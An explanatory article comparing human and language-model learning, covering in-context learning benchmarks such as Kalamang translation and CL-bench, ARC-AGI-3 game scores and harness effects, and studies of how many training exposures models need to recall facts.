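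GPT-5.4, a newer model, did no better. It played through the same kind of web page that people had used and scored 27 per cent during learning and 18 per cent on the test. It tended to repeat its choices whether or not they worked. Its scores may partly reflect trouble using the page's visual interface.

The test included two new potions whose recipes players could work out from the others. Both people and Gemini did poorly on these, averaging 15 and 9 per cent respectively, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Gemini's results also show that models can explore, as people do.

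### Learning a language from a grammar book

The material in both experiments would fit on a page or two. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger lesson. It tested translation of Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Models received extracts from a grammar, a word list and sentences with English translations. One person learned Kalamang from the same materials.

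The benchmark scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters it shares with a reference translation. The person scored 51.6 translating into English and 57.0 translating into Kalamang, while the best model scores were 44.7 and 45.8, respectively. The following year, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, whose context window could hold the entire book, had scored slightly above the person when translating into Kalamang.

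That result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The human score comes from a single learner, and we don't know how well other people would do or how much that learner would have improved with more study. The test has only about 50 sentences in each direction, so chance could account for a small lead. Character overlap with a reference translation is also only a rough guide to accuracy.

A more basic objection is that almost all of the improvement came from the book's translated sentences, not its explanations of grammar. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) found this by separating the two in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* They found the same for Nepali and Guarani, which were already in the models' training data. A small translation model fine-tuned on the sentences also did about as well as a language model given the book.

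The models thus seem to have learned mainly from the solved examples in the grammar book, the kind of in-context learning that earlier experiments had already demonstrated. The result gives little reason to think that they could read a rule and apply it, as a student does with a textbook. The grammatical information helped more with tasks about grammar itself, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed. These models are now two or three years old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can learn from a book.

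### Knowledge found only in the prompt

CL-bench tests whether models can learn rules from a long document. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University released it in February. It has 500 contexts, which include the laws of an invented country, manuals for new products, the rules of made-up games and tables of experimental data. Specialists wrote 1,899 tasks about them, spending around 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented the material, altered real material or chose subjects obscure enough to be rare in training data. When the researchers withheld the context, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks, so the answers depend on the context.

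GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 21.1 per cent, and the average was 17.2 per cent. In most of the tasks, the model has to apply knowledge given explicitly in the context. In the hardest category, it has to work out a pattern from data or predict what a simulated environment will do, and the average fell to 11.8 per cent. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks about legal and regulatory texts, which are laid out like reference manuals, but most solved fewer than 15 per cent of the tasks based on new mathematical systems.

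All the models whose results the researchers broke down by length did worse on longer contexts. Making GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. GPT-5.2, a later version, scored 5.6 points lower than GPT-5.1, partly because it often lost track of a long argument or broke a rule stated in the context.

In one failed task, the model was given a manual for software that controls a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants to send hazardous material in gusting wind and asks for a command to override the safety checks, but no such command exists. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused and suggested an alternative. However, the alternative left out a command the manual requires, which requests permission to enter the airspace, and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer counted as a complete failure, even though the model had learned something from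 the manual.

The scoring is strict, because a task counts as solved only if the answer satisfies every item on a checklist written by specialists. The checklists average 16.6 items. A model with a 96 per cent chance of passing each of 17 items, independently of the others, would fail half of its tasks. GPT-5.1 marked the answers, including its own, but two other models agreed with more than 90 per cent of its verdicts.

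In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 passed 76 per cent of the individual checklist items but only 22.55 per cent of the tasks. It missed exactly one item on 281 tasks. If one miss were acceptable, it would have passed about 37 per cent of the tasks.

Three-quarters of those single misses were failures to follow a local rule, such as one requiring a particular label, order or check in the answer. The rule was in the context, but the user's question usually didn't mention it. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods for finding relevant passages or checking answers, and none improved the score by more than a point. They then had the model list the context's requirements before answering, compare its draft with the list and fix whatever it had missed. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14 per cent, which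 they reported in July 2026 as the best result so far. Using lists made for other tasks lowered the score below its starting point, so the extra work alone didn't explain the improvement.

This resembles the result with the chess ranking. Llama could use a ranking when given one, and GPT-5.1 could write a good list of requirements when asked, but neither reliably did so without help. The CL-bench result is more worrying for anyone who relies on these systems, because GPT-5.1 is a much stronger model than Llama and was already reasoning before it answered.

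CL-bench also comes closer than the earlier experiments to testing Steven Byrnes's prediction that a model could not make sense of a giant textbook on an entirely new science. Its low scores seem to support him, but most of the near misses came from overlooked requirements rather than a failure to understand the subject, and its longest inputs, at 65,000 tokens, are far shorter than such a textbook. The low scores on finding patterns in data are better evidence for his view.

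Models may be able to score higher than 28 per cent. GPT-5.1 has had several successors, and the same method also improved the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and a smaller Qwen model. A newer model won't necessarily do better, though, as GPT-5.2's lower score shows.

Dou and colleagues describe learning from context as something people do naturally, but they tested no people on CL-bench, so nobody knows what share of the tasks a person would solve. Their reason is that the specialists who wrote the material already know it, while other people may lack the background to follow it. For later work, they suggest giving beginners in each subject a fixed time to study.

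Such a study looks feasible for many of the contexts. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) gives their median length as 20,000 characters, or roughly 3,300 words, which an adult can read in about 15 minutes. Participants should be able to consult the text while they answer, as the models can, and markers should apply the same checklists. People also forget to include required labels, and they might do worse under all-or-nothing marking than the benchmark's designers expect.

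The same group's follow-up, *CL-bench Life* (2026), replaces the specialist documents with everyday material such as long group chats and fragmentary records of someone's activities. The best of ten models solved 19.3 per cent of its 405 tasks, and the average was 13.8 per cent. Most people deal with group chats every day, so suitable participants should be easier to recruit than for CL-bench.

### Which tasks favour which learner

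Models have the advantage when a lesson is short, its answers are explicit and the text stays available during the test. The chess experiment measured this directly, with two repetitions for models and ten for people. Models can also keep an exact record of many attempts, which must have helped Gemini 2.5 Pro find and remember almost every potion recipe.

People do better than models when they are tested on material in a different form from the one they were taught. They handled reversed and chained comparisons better than models that had learned the same statements more completely. They also did better than most of the models when they had to decide for themselves what was worth learning, though Gemini was a clear exception. People did both from memory, which a model can do only after its weights have changed. In the one experiment that directly compared people with models trained by changing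 their weights, the models needed more repetitions and gave worse answers on the test.

There is no good comparison yet of how well people and models learn from long documents. The Kalamang test compared models with only one person, and CL-bench has no human results. The low scores show that models often fail to apply what they read in a document, but they don't show that people would do better. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, does have human results, but it tests a different kind of task, discovering rules by acting.

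## Learning unfamiliar games by playing them

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games in which players must find out for themselves what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. In the experiments described so far, by contrast, learners received a lesson, a manual or at least a description of the game. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and explained its design in a technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

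Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player acts by pressing one of up to five keys, undoing a move or clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make the games unlike existing ones.

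The designers tested candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people attempted each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. So ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve all the games means that some of the people who tried each game solved it. A successful attempt typically took about eight minutes.

Anyone can play 25 of the games, which are easier than the rest. The official test for commercial models uses 55 games that ARC Prize keeps private. ARC Prize reserves the other 55 for a competition.

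### Scoring by moves

ARC Prize scores a player by action efficiency, which is how few moves the player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. The formula for one level is:

level score = min(1.15, human actions / model actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions and the model takes 40, the ratio is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, so the model scores 25 per cent. A model that takes 100 actions scores 4 per cent, and the test stops it there because models may use at most five times the human baseline.

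Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, and add up to 15. A model that finished all five levels in twice the human number of actions would score 25 per cent for the game. A model that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. The total score is the average over all games.

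A model can earn a small bonus for beating the human baseline on a level. The technical report gives the maximum score for a level as 115 per cent, but its printed formula squares 1.15, which allows 132 per cent. Because the score for a whole game is capped at 100 per cent, the bonus can only make up for slow play on other levels of the same game. We therefore can't tell from a perfect total how far a model beat people, or whether it beat them on every level.

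Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can reason at any length between moves, and call tools if it has them, without lowering its score. ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run, but the score doesn't include it. The score measures how much experience of a game a player needs, and a player can make up for a lack of experience with a great deal of computation.

ARC Prize has changed the human baseline once. At launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players, with no bonus for beating it, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By 20 April ARC Prize had relaxed it to the median of the people who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if their number was even. If the second-best player needed 15 actions and the median player 20, a model that took 20 would have scored 56 per cent before the change and 100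 per cent after it.

Each level's baseline is based only on people who finished it, so a typical tester scores well below 100 per cent. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

### From below 1 per cent to nearly 100

To play, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it each grid and carries out its moves. ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

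| 2026 | Model | Harness | Human baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official minimal | Second-best of ten | 0.37% |
| April revision | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official minimal | Median | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Median | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Median | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Median | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Median | 99.9% |

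The July scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't list the harness used for each score. Claude Opus 5 was probably run with the Standard harness, because its score predates GPT-6 Astra, the first model for which ARC Prize reported scores from both harnesses.

In September, ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Those figures come from a Provider Adapter run at the highest reasoning setting, which scored 98.6 per cent. The run that scored 99.9 per cent used a lower reasoning setting.

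On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, up from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, which is a very large rise for two months. Many reports compare Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent instead, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two scores come from different harnesses.

Other companies soon caught up. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The foundation released its annual results on 4 December, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives scores on the Standard harness for some of these models. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3. Faisal was writing for a small technology site, so the Standard scores need confirmation, but his figure of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 with the adapter matches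 ARC Prize's table.

### How earlier models failed

In the spring, the best models could barely get past the first level. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of two models that had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its fourth move, Claude Opus 4.7 knew which key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key pour the paint. It never connected these two facts, and it scored zero.

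Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and wasted moves testing that idea. The prior knowledge that lets a model recognise a familiar task from a few examples hindered it here.

Sometimes a model won a level without working out its rules. Opus completed the first level of another game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake, and winning increased Opus's confidence in the false rule. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them.

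ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 failed to settle on any theory, whereas Opus settled on wrong ones. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirror effect but went on to compare the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence about GPT-5.5 comes from a separate run that prompted it to explain itself, because it didn't return its reasoning in the official test.

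### What the model can remember

The harness may have caused part of GPT-5.5's trouble. OpenAI made this argument about a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

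The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 42 grids. One level of a public game takes people around 50 actions, so even a model that played it as well as a person could lose the record of its first moves before it finished.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can carry on. On the public games, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while its output fell to about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the result, since it sells the interface that provides these features. But ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra later showed the same effect on the private games:

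| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

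With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning set to "none", far more than it scored on the Standard harness at the highest setting. If "none" switches hidden reasoning off, the adapter had no hidden reasoning to preserve, and most of that gain must have come from how the adapter handles the history of the game. On the Standard harness, "none" beat "low", possibly because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

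The Standard harness therefore partly tests note-taking. Astra was good at this and invented a compact shorthand. One of its notes recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. Even so, its notes were a poor substitute for a fuller record.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings if they are available to any customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark. TNW objects that an assembled system achieved the 99.9 per cent score, while OpenAI sells a model, but TNW acknowledges that any developer can use the same features.

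The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same interface.

### Agents that write programs

Some harnesses also let a model write and run code. A team at Duke University built one in which the model used Python to search the record of its own moves. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent. On another game, the model scored zero with or without it.

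ARC Prize concluded that perception wasn't holding the models back, since Opus could evidently read the grid well enough to win when it had the right strategy. The replays of Opus 4.7 support this conclusion, because it saw the bucket turn and the paint pour. Some grids may still be harder for models to read, which could explain the game that stayed at zero. People see the games as coloured pictures, while models receive them as text.

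Before the launch, a much simpler program had done better than the chatbots. Tufa Labs won a preview competition in 2025 with 12.58 per cent, using a small image-processing network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. The program then tried a wide range of actions to find a winning combination. The competition used only three hidden games, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the official ones, but predicting which actions would have a visible effect was apparently enough to complete some levels.

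GPT-6 Astra used code more ambitiously, writing a new set of tools for each game when ARC Prize gave it a place to run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

Such programs can save a lot of moves, because a model that has written an accurate copy of a game's rules can try thousands of sequences of moves in the copy and play only the best one. The trials don't count as actions. Human testers had no code interpreter or notepad, so ARC Prize treats these runs as a test of the model together with its tools. The comparison with the median tester came from the Provider Adapter run instead.

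Adding components to a system doesn't always help. ARC Prize reports that one prize-winning entry in the 2026 competition scored highest with all its extra components turned off. Tufa Labs won the final round with 72.56 per cent, according to Faisal, and nobody won the grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

### Do models now learn new games faster than people?

ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, measured in moves. Before the launch, the foundation expected that even a model that could solve the games would need much more exploration than a person, but Astra's results contradicted this.

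The human standard leaves out everyone who gave up on a level, which favours people. But testers earned five dollars for each game they finished and nothing extra for finishing in fewer moves. Pressing a key takes almost no effort, so trying things out may well be quicker than thinking them through, and people may have used more moves than they needed. ARC Prize also compared Astra with the median player, so the result doesn't show how it would do against the best.

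Astra costs much more than a person. Its Provider Adapter run at the highest setting cost $17,332, or about $315 a game if it covered the 55 private games once. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, or about $18 if they finished it. Value for money was far worse in the spring, when GPT-5.5 cost around $10,000 to run and scored 0.43 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

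The result also applies only to the leading models. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October, scored 2.82 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, although it solved 89 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles that comes with worked examples. Such a model evidently learns a rule much more easily from worked examples than by experiment.

The games are small, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Every game has a fixed goal, and the player can take as long as it likes over a move. These conditions suit a player that builds an exact model of the rules and plans ahead, but a new job or an unfamiliar town may not offer them. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. It also declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

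Training is harder to rule out. Developers can't train on the private games, but they can generate thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. ARC Prize made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones on purpose, which makes this kind of training less useful. Practice with grids, keys and hidden goals could still help.

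In its account of Astra, ARC Prize doesn't report whether OpenAI trained the model on games of this kind. Three companies' scores rose from below 1 per cent to above 97 within eight months, which could reflect better general learning, practice with the format or both. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games before, so they had relevant practice too. Testing models on games with a new interface, before developers could prepare for it, would help to separate the two explanations. ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says is due in early 2027, will instead test whether models can come up with new ideas.

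## How often a model must see a fact to remember it

To remember a fact beyond one conversation, a model has to store it in its weights during training. Each occurrence of the fact in the training text is one exposure. Estimates of how many exposures a model needs range from about three to about a thousand, largely because researchers have tested for different kinds of memory.

### What one exposure does

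Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks." The spice is made up, and *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) used the sentence in an experiment described below. At first the model gives "celery" a very low probability after "extracted from". A training step on the sentence raises that probability slightly. Later steps on other text partly undo the gain, because many facts share the same weights.

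In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this step by step. They resumed the training of OLMo, an open model whose developers had published partly trained versions and the training data. They had GPT-4 write passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and inserted these into the ordinary training text. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times at intervals of 100 training steps, either as identical copies or reworded each time.

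After every training step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to a key phrase from the passage. The probability jumped within a few steps of each exposure, then fell while the model trained on other text. It didn't fall all the way back before the next exposure, so the gains added up.

A toy calculation shows why the spacing matters. Say that each exposure makes the right word ten times as likely, and that the word starts at one in a million. If the model keeps 90 per cent of its accumulated gain until the next exposure, the total gain after n exposures, counted in powers of ten, is

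1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

After seven exposures the total gain is 5.2 powers of ten, which raises the word's probability from one in a million to about one in six. If the model keeps only half of its gain from one exposure to the next, the total never reaches 2, and the probability stays below one in 10,000 however long the training lasts.

Chang and colleagues suspect that models fail to learn rare facts because the gap between exposures is too long, so the model loses each gain before the next exposure. They call this limit the "learnability threshold". It is still a hypothesis, because they estimated when the gain would run out by extending a fitted line and did not observe it directly.

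Real forgetting is also less regular than in the toy calculation. It slows down. OLMo lost about as much of its gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Identical copies raised the probability more than paraphrases did, but that gain faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two were at a similar level. Forgetting was faster when the researchers cut the text in each training step to a sixteenth.

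The version of OLMo with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure to a fact than the version with 1 billion. Pretraining teaches a model to learn from its prompt, but in this experiment more pretraining didn't clearly make the model quicker at storing facts. It gained no more per exposure after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion.

### Side effects, correct answers and exact text

A model trained on the sentence about Arqous might later reproduce it word for word, answer a question about where the spice comes from, or only become more likely to mention celery when the subject is spices.

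The last of these takes the fewest exposures. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on short texts that each contained an unexpected keyword. After about three presentations, the keyword became more likely in unrelated contexts too. The effect was larger for keywords that the model had given a lower probability before training. This shift doesn't mean that the model can recall the text, but it may be enough for a few harmful documents to have an effect, as "Patterns that models learn and evaluators do not see" discusses.

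A model must usually see a fact dozens or hundreds of times before it can answer questions about it correctly. Gaber and colleagues made up 2,048 facts and used a language model to write 200 to 300 short texts about each one, in the style of blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. They mixed these into the pretraining text at different rates, then tested the trained models with four-option questions in new wording. Accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 exposures or so and levelled off near 1,000. In English, it went from 34 per cent with no exposures to 96 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

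Lu and Zhang (2026) got lower counts in *What the Loss Curve Misses*. They wrote biographies of invented people, with details such as employer and birthplace, and showed a model each person's facts between 1 and 256 times. When the biographies were scattered through ordinary web text, the model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 per cent as exposures increased from about 10 to 100.

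The most commonly quoted figure is 1,000 exposures, from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025), which also used invented biographies. Gaber and colleagues cite it as finding near-perfect memorization at that number. With 100 exposures, the models stored only about half as much information per weight. But Allen-Zhu and Li were measuring how much a model can hold when it is full (see "How much a model knows, and across how many fields"). A model with room to spare may need fewer exposures for any single fact.

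Exact text is even harder for models to remember. In *Quantifying memorization across neural language models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) gave models the beginnings of training passages and checked whether they continued them word for word. Larger models reproduced more, and the share of passages reproduced rose with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, so going from 10 copies to 100 raised it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

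In a more controlled test, von Arx and Dieudonné (*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, 2026) trained a model on 103 billion tokens of web pages and old books, repeating some book excerpts up to 128 times. They gave it 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 32. They counted an excerpt as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

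Only 3,279 of about 337,000 passages, or 1 per cent, met this standard, partly because most of the excerpts had appeared fewer than 128 times. But even if every success had come from the most repeated excerpts, the model would have succeeded on just 12 per cent of the passages tested in that group. It did better when the prompt came from the beginning of an excerpt.

Von Arx and Dieudonné trained a second model on the same excerpts, cutting each copy at different points and making the model fill in the missing middle. It could reproduce 2,230 passages exactly, fewer than the first model, but its attempts overlapped slightly more with the originals on average. Seeing a text in varied forms seems to help a model remember the gist of a passage more than its exact words.

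### Why the counts differ

| Experiment | Weights | How the fact appeared | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Various | Short text with an odd keyword | Keyword in unrelated contexts | Effect after about 3 exposures |
| Lu and Zhang | 43 million | Biographies with a few set phrasings | Completing a familiar sentence | 20 to 80% recall between about 10 and 100 |
| Gaber and colleagues | 360 million | Hundreds of paraphrases | Four-option questions | Steep rise to about 300, level near 1,000 |
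| von Arx and Dieudonné | 3 billion | Repeated book excerpts | Next 32 tokens, word for word | At most 12% at 128 |

Larger models need fewer exposures, other things being equal, but size can't explain the differences in this table. Lu and Zhang's model was by far the smallest of the last three, yet it needed fewer exposures than Gaber and colleagues' model.

Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Lu and Zhang gave their model the beginning of a sentence it had seen in training and checked only the first token of its answer. Gaber and colleagues asked questions in wording that never occurred in the training text. Their accuracy figures also include lucky guesses, and some facts are easier to guess than others. When they repeated the experiment with facts about people who had common names, the model answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly before it had seen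 the facts at all.

The gaps between repetitions also differ. Lu and Zhang trained on a billion tokens, so a fact with 100 exposures came up every 10 million tokens on average. In the book experiment, even an excerpt with 128 copies came up only about once every 800 million tokens. If Chang and colleagues are right about forgetting, the model would have forgotten much of what it learned during these longer gaps.

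The wording of the training text also matters. Unless the aim is to recite one sentence, a model learns more from a hundred different sentences about a fact than from a hundred copies of the same one. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that, in earlier work, models could answer questions about a fact only if pretraining had presented it in several phrasings. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that when models had to apply a fact, those trained on one repeated statement gave fewer fully correct answers than those trained on varied examples.

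The precision of the arithmetic also affects how many exposures a model needs. Lu and Zhang trained the same network with its main calculations rounded to 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which can make training cheaper. It needed about 1.3 times as many exposures for the same recall when trained only on biographies, and 1.5 times as many in ordinary web text. The average prediction error, which developers normally watch, differed by only 0.5 and 2 per cent respectively. Common facts dominate that average, so a developer could easily miss that the model was learning rare ones more slowly.

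### Common and rare facts in real text

Outside these experiments, researchers don't control how often a fact appears, so they have to count. In *Large language models struggle to learn long-tail knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues counted, for each trivia question, the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered roughly 25 per cent of the questions that had about 10 such documents and more than 55 per cent of those that had 10,000.

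*From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in eight small models trained on Wikipedia for the study. The researchers counted the sentences that named both halves of a fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. The models chose the right answer for 26 to 33 per cent of facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and for 79 to 89 per cent of facts with 1,024 or more. Larger models did better on the rarer facts but not consistently on the common ones.

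The researchers summed up each model with a formula:

probability of recall = 1 - 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of occurrences and α reflects how much a model gains from them. A Llama-type model with 208 million weights had an α of 0.103, so it would reach 50 per cent recall after about 240 occurrences. With 360 million weights, α was 0.120 and the model would need about 110. A small model of the older GPT-2 type had an α of 0.084 and would need about 840.

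These halfway points are rough because the formula fits common facts badly. It predicts that the larger Llama model would recall only 78 per cent of facts that occur 100,000 times, but the model recalled 85 per cent of all facts that occur more than 1,024 times.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested a bigger model, the 7-billion-weight OLMo, on 1,197 facts in twelve languages. The probability of recall rose almost linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, with a correlation of 0.93. In English, a cut-off of 108 documents best separated recalled facts from the rest, sorting 82 per cent of the facts correctly.

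That cut-off probably isn't a threshold for learning a fact. OLMo recalled about 80 per cent of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been right almost as often as using the cut-off. The best cut-offs in other languages ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic.

All of these counts contain errors, which can make them too low or too high. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that a search for an exact sentence misses any copy with different punctuation or line breaks, so it finds too few exposures. A search for two names finds too many if the text mentions both without stating the fact. Gaber and colleagues suggest that this overcounting may be why models seem to learn more slowly in studies of natural text than in controlled experiments.

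Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, tried to count facts more accurately by marking every mention of a person, place or thing in Wikipedia, including nicknames and phrases such as "the team". Models trained on this text learned facts better when the text used explicit names. Their accuracy reached 66 per cent on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but was only 7.4 per cent over all questions. The models also forgot frequent facts more than rare ones during training, presumably because they had never learned most of the rare ones.

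### The delay before recall begins

A model may recall nothing from its first exposures to a set of facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on invented biographies and tested it on sentences it hadn't seen. The model soon learned general patterns, such as that a birthplace is a city and which cities are common. Its performance then stayed for a long time at the level those patterns alone would allow, before it began to recall where particular people were born.

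This plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. With twice as many people, each appears half as often, so the plateau seems to last until each person has appeared a certain number of times.

During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to the person's name when predicting a birthplace or an employer. To test whether this caused the delay, the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, and the plateau disappeared. The model therefore uses some of the early exposures to learn a general method of recall, which it can apply to later facts.

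For this reason, counts from small models trained from scratch may overstate how many times a pretrained model must see a fact. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, OLMo's probabilities rose immediately after it trained on the invented passages. This fits the explanation, because OLMo had already trained on at least 170 billion tokens.

Another advantage of real text is that it mentions some people far more often than others. When Zucchet and colleagues made some individuals appear more often in the training data, the plateau became shorter, but the model took longer to learn about the rest. They got the best results by changing this balance during training.

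Adding new people afterwards was harder. Fine-tuning on new biographies quickly damaged the model's recall of the old ones. The model also gave confident wrong answers about people absent from its training data. These errors began when it first learned real facts.

### The same fact in two languages

Seeing a fact in one language may barely help a model recall it in another. To measure this, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on equal amounts of English and Arabic, presenting each invented fact up to about 1,000 times in either language. On average, an exposure in the other language helped 0.9 per cent as much as one in the language of the test, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. At that rate, more than a hundred Arabic sentences about Arqous would help with an English question as much as one English sentence. In a model with 7 billion weights, the figure was 5.9 per cent.

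Differences in grammar or culture can't fully explain this. The researchers also trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens, and again nothing carried over between them. When they made matching tokens share half the numbers in their vectors, an exposure in one copy became worth 83 per cent of an exposure in the other. For real Arabic, replacing each word with the tokens of its English translation raised the figure from 0.9 to 12.6 per cent, which still left most of the gap.

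Liu and colleagues did find some transfer between languages in OLMo, mostly from English and for certain types of fact involving names. It was more common in languages that use the Latin alphabet. They contrast this with bilingual people, who remember a fact best in the language in which they learned it but can usually recall it in their other language.

### How many encounters people need

Young children can learn something about a word from a single use. In *Acquiring a single new word* (1978), Carey and Bartlett describe asking nursery-school children to fetch "the chromium tray, not the blue one", where the "chromium" tray was olive green. About a week later, many of the children remembered something about the word, such as that it was a colour, but few had learned exactly which colour. This partial learning is closer to the side effects that Sun and colleagues measured in models than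 to a correct answer, though it took one exposure instead of three.

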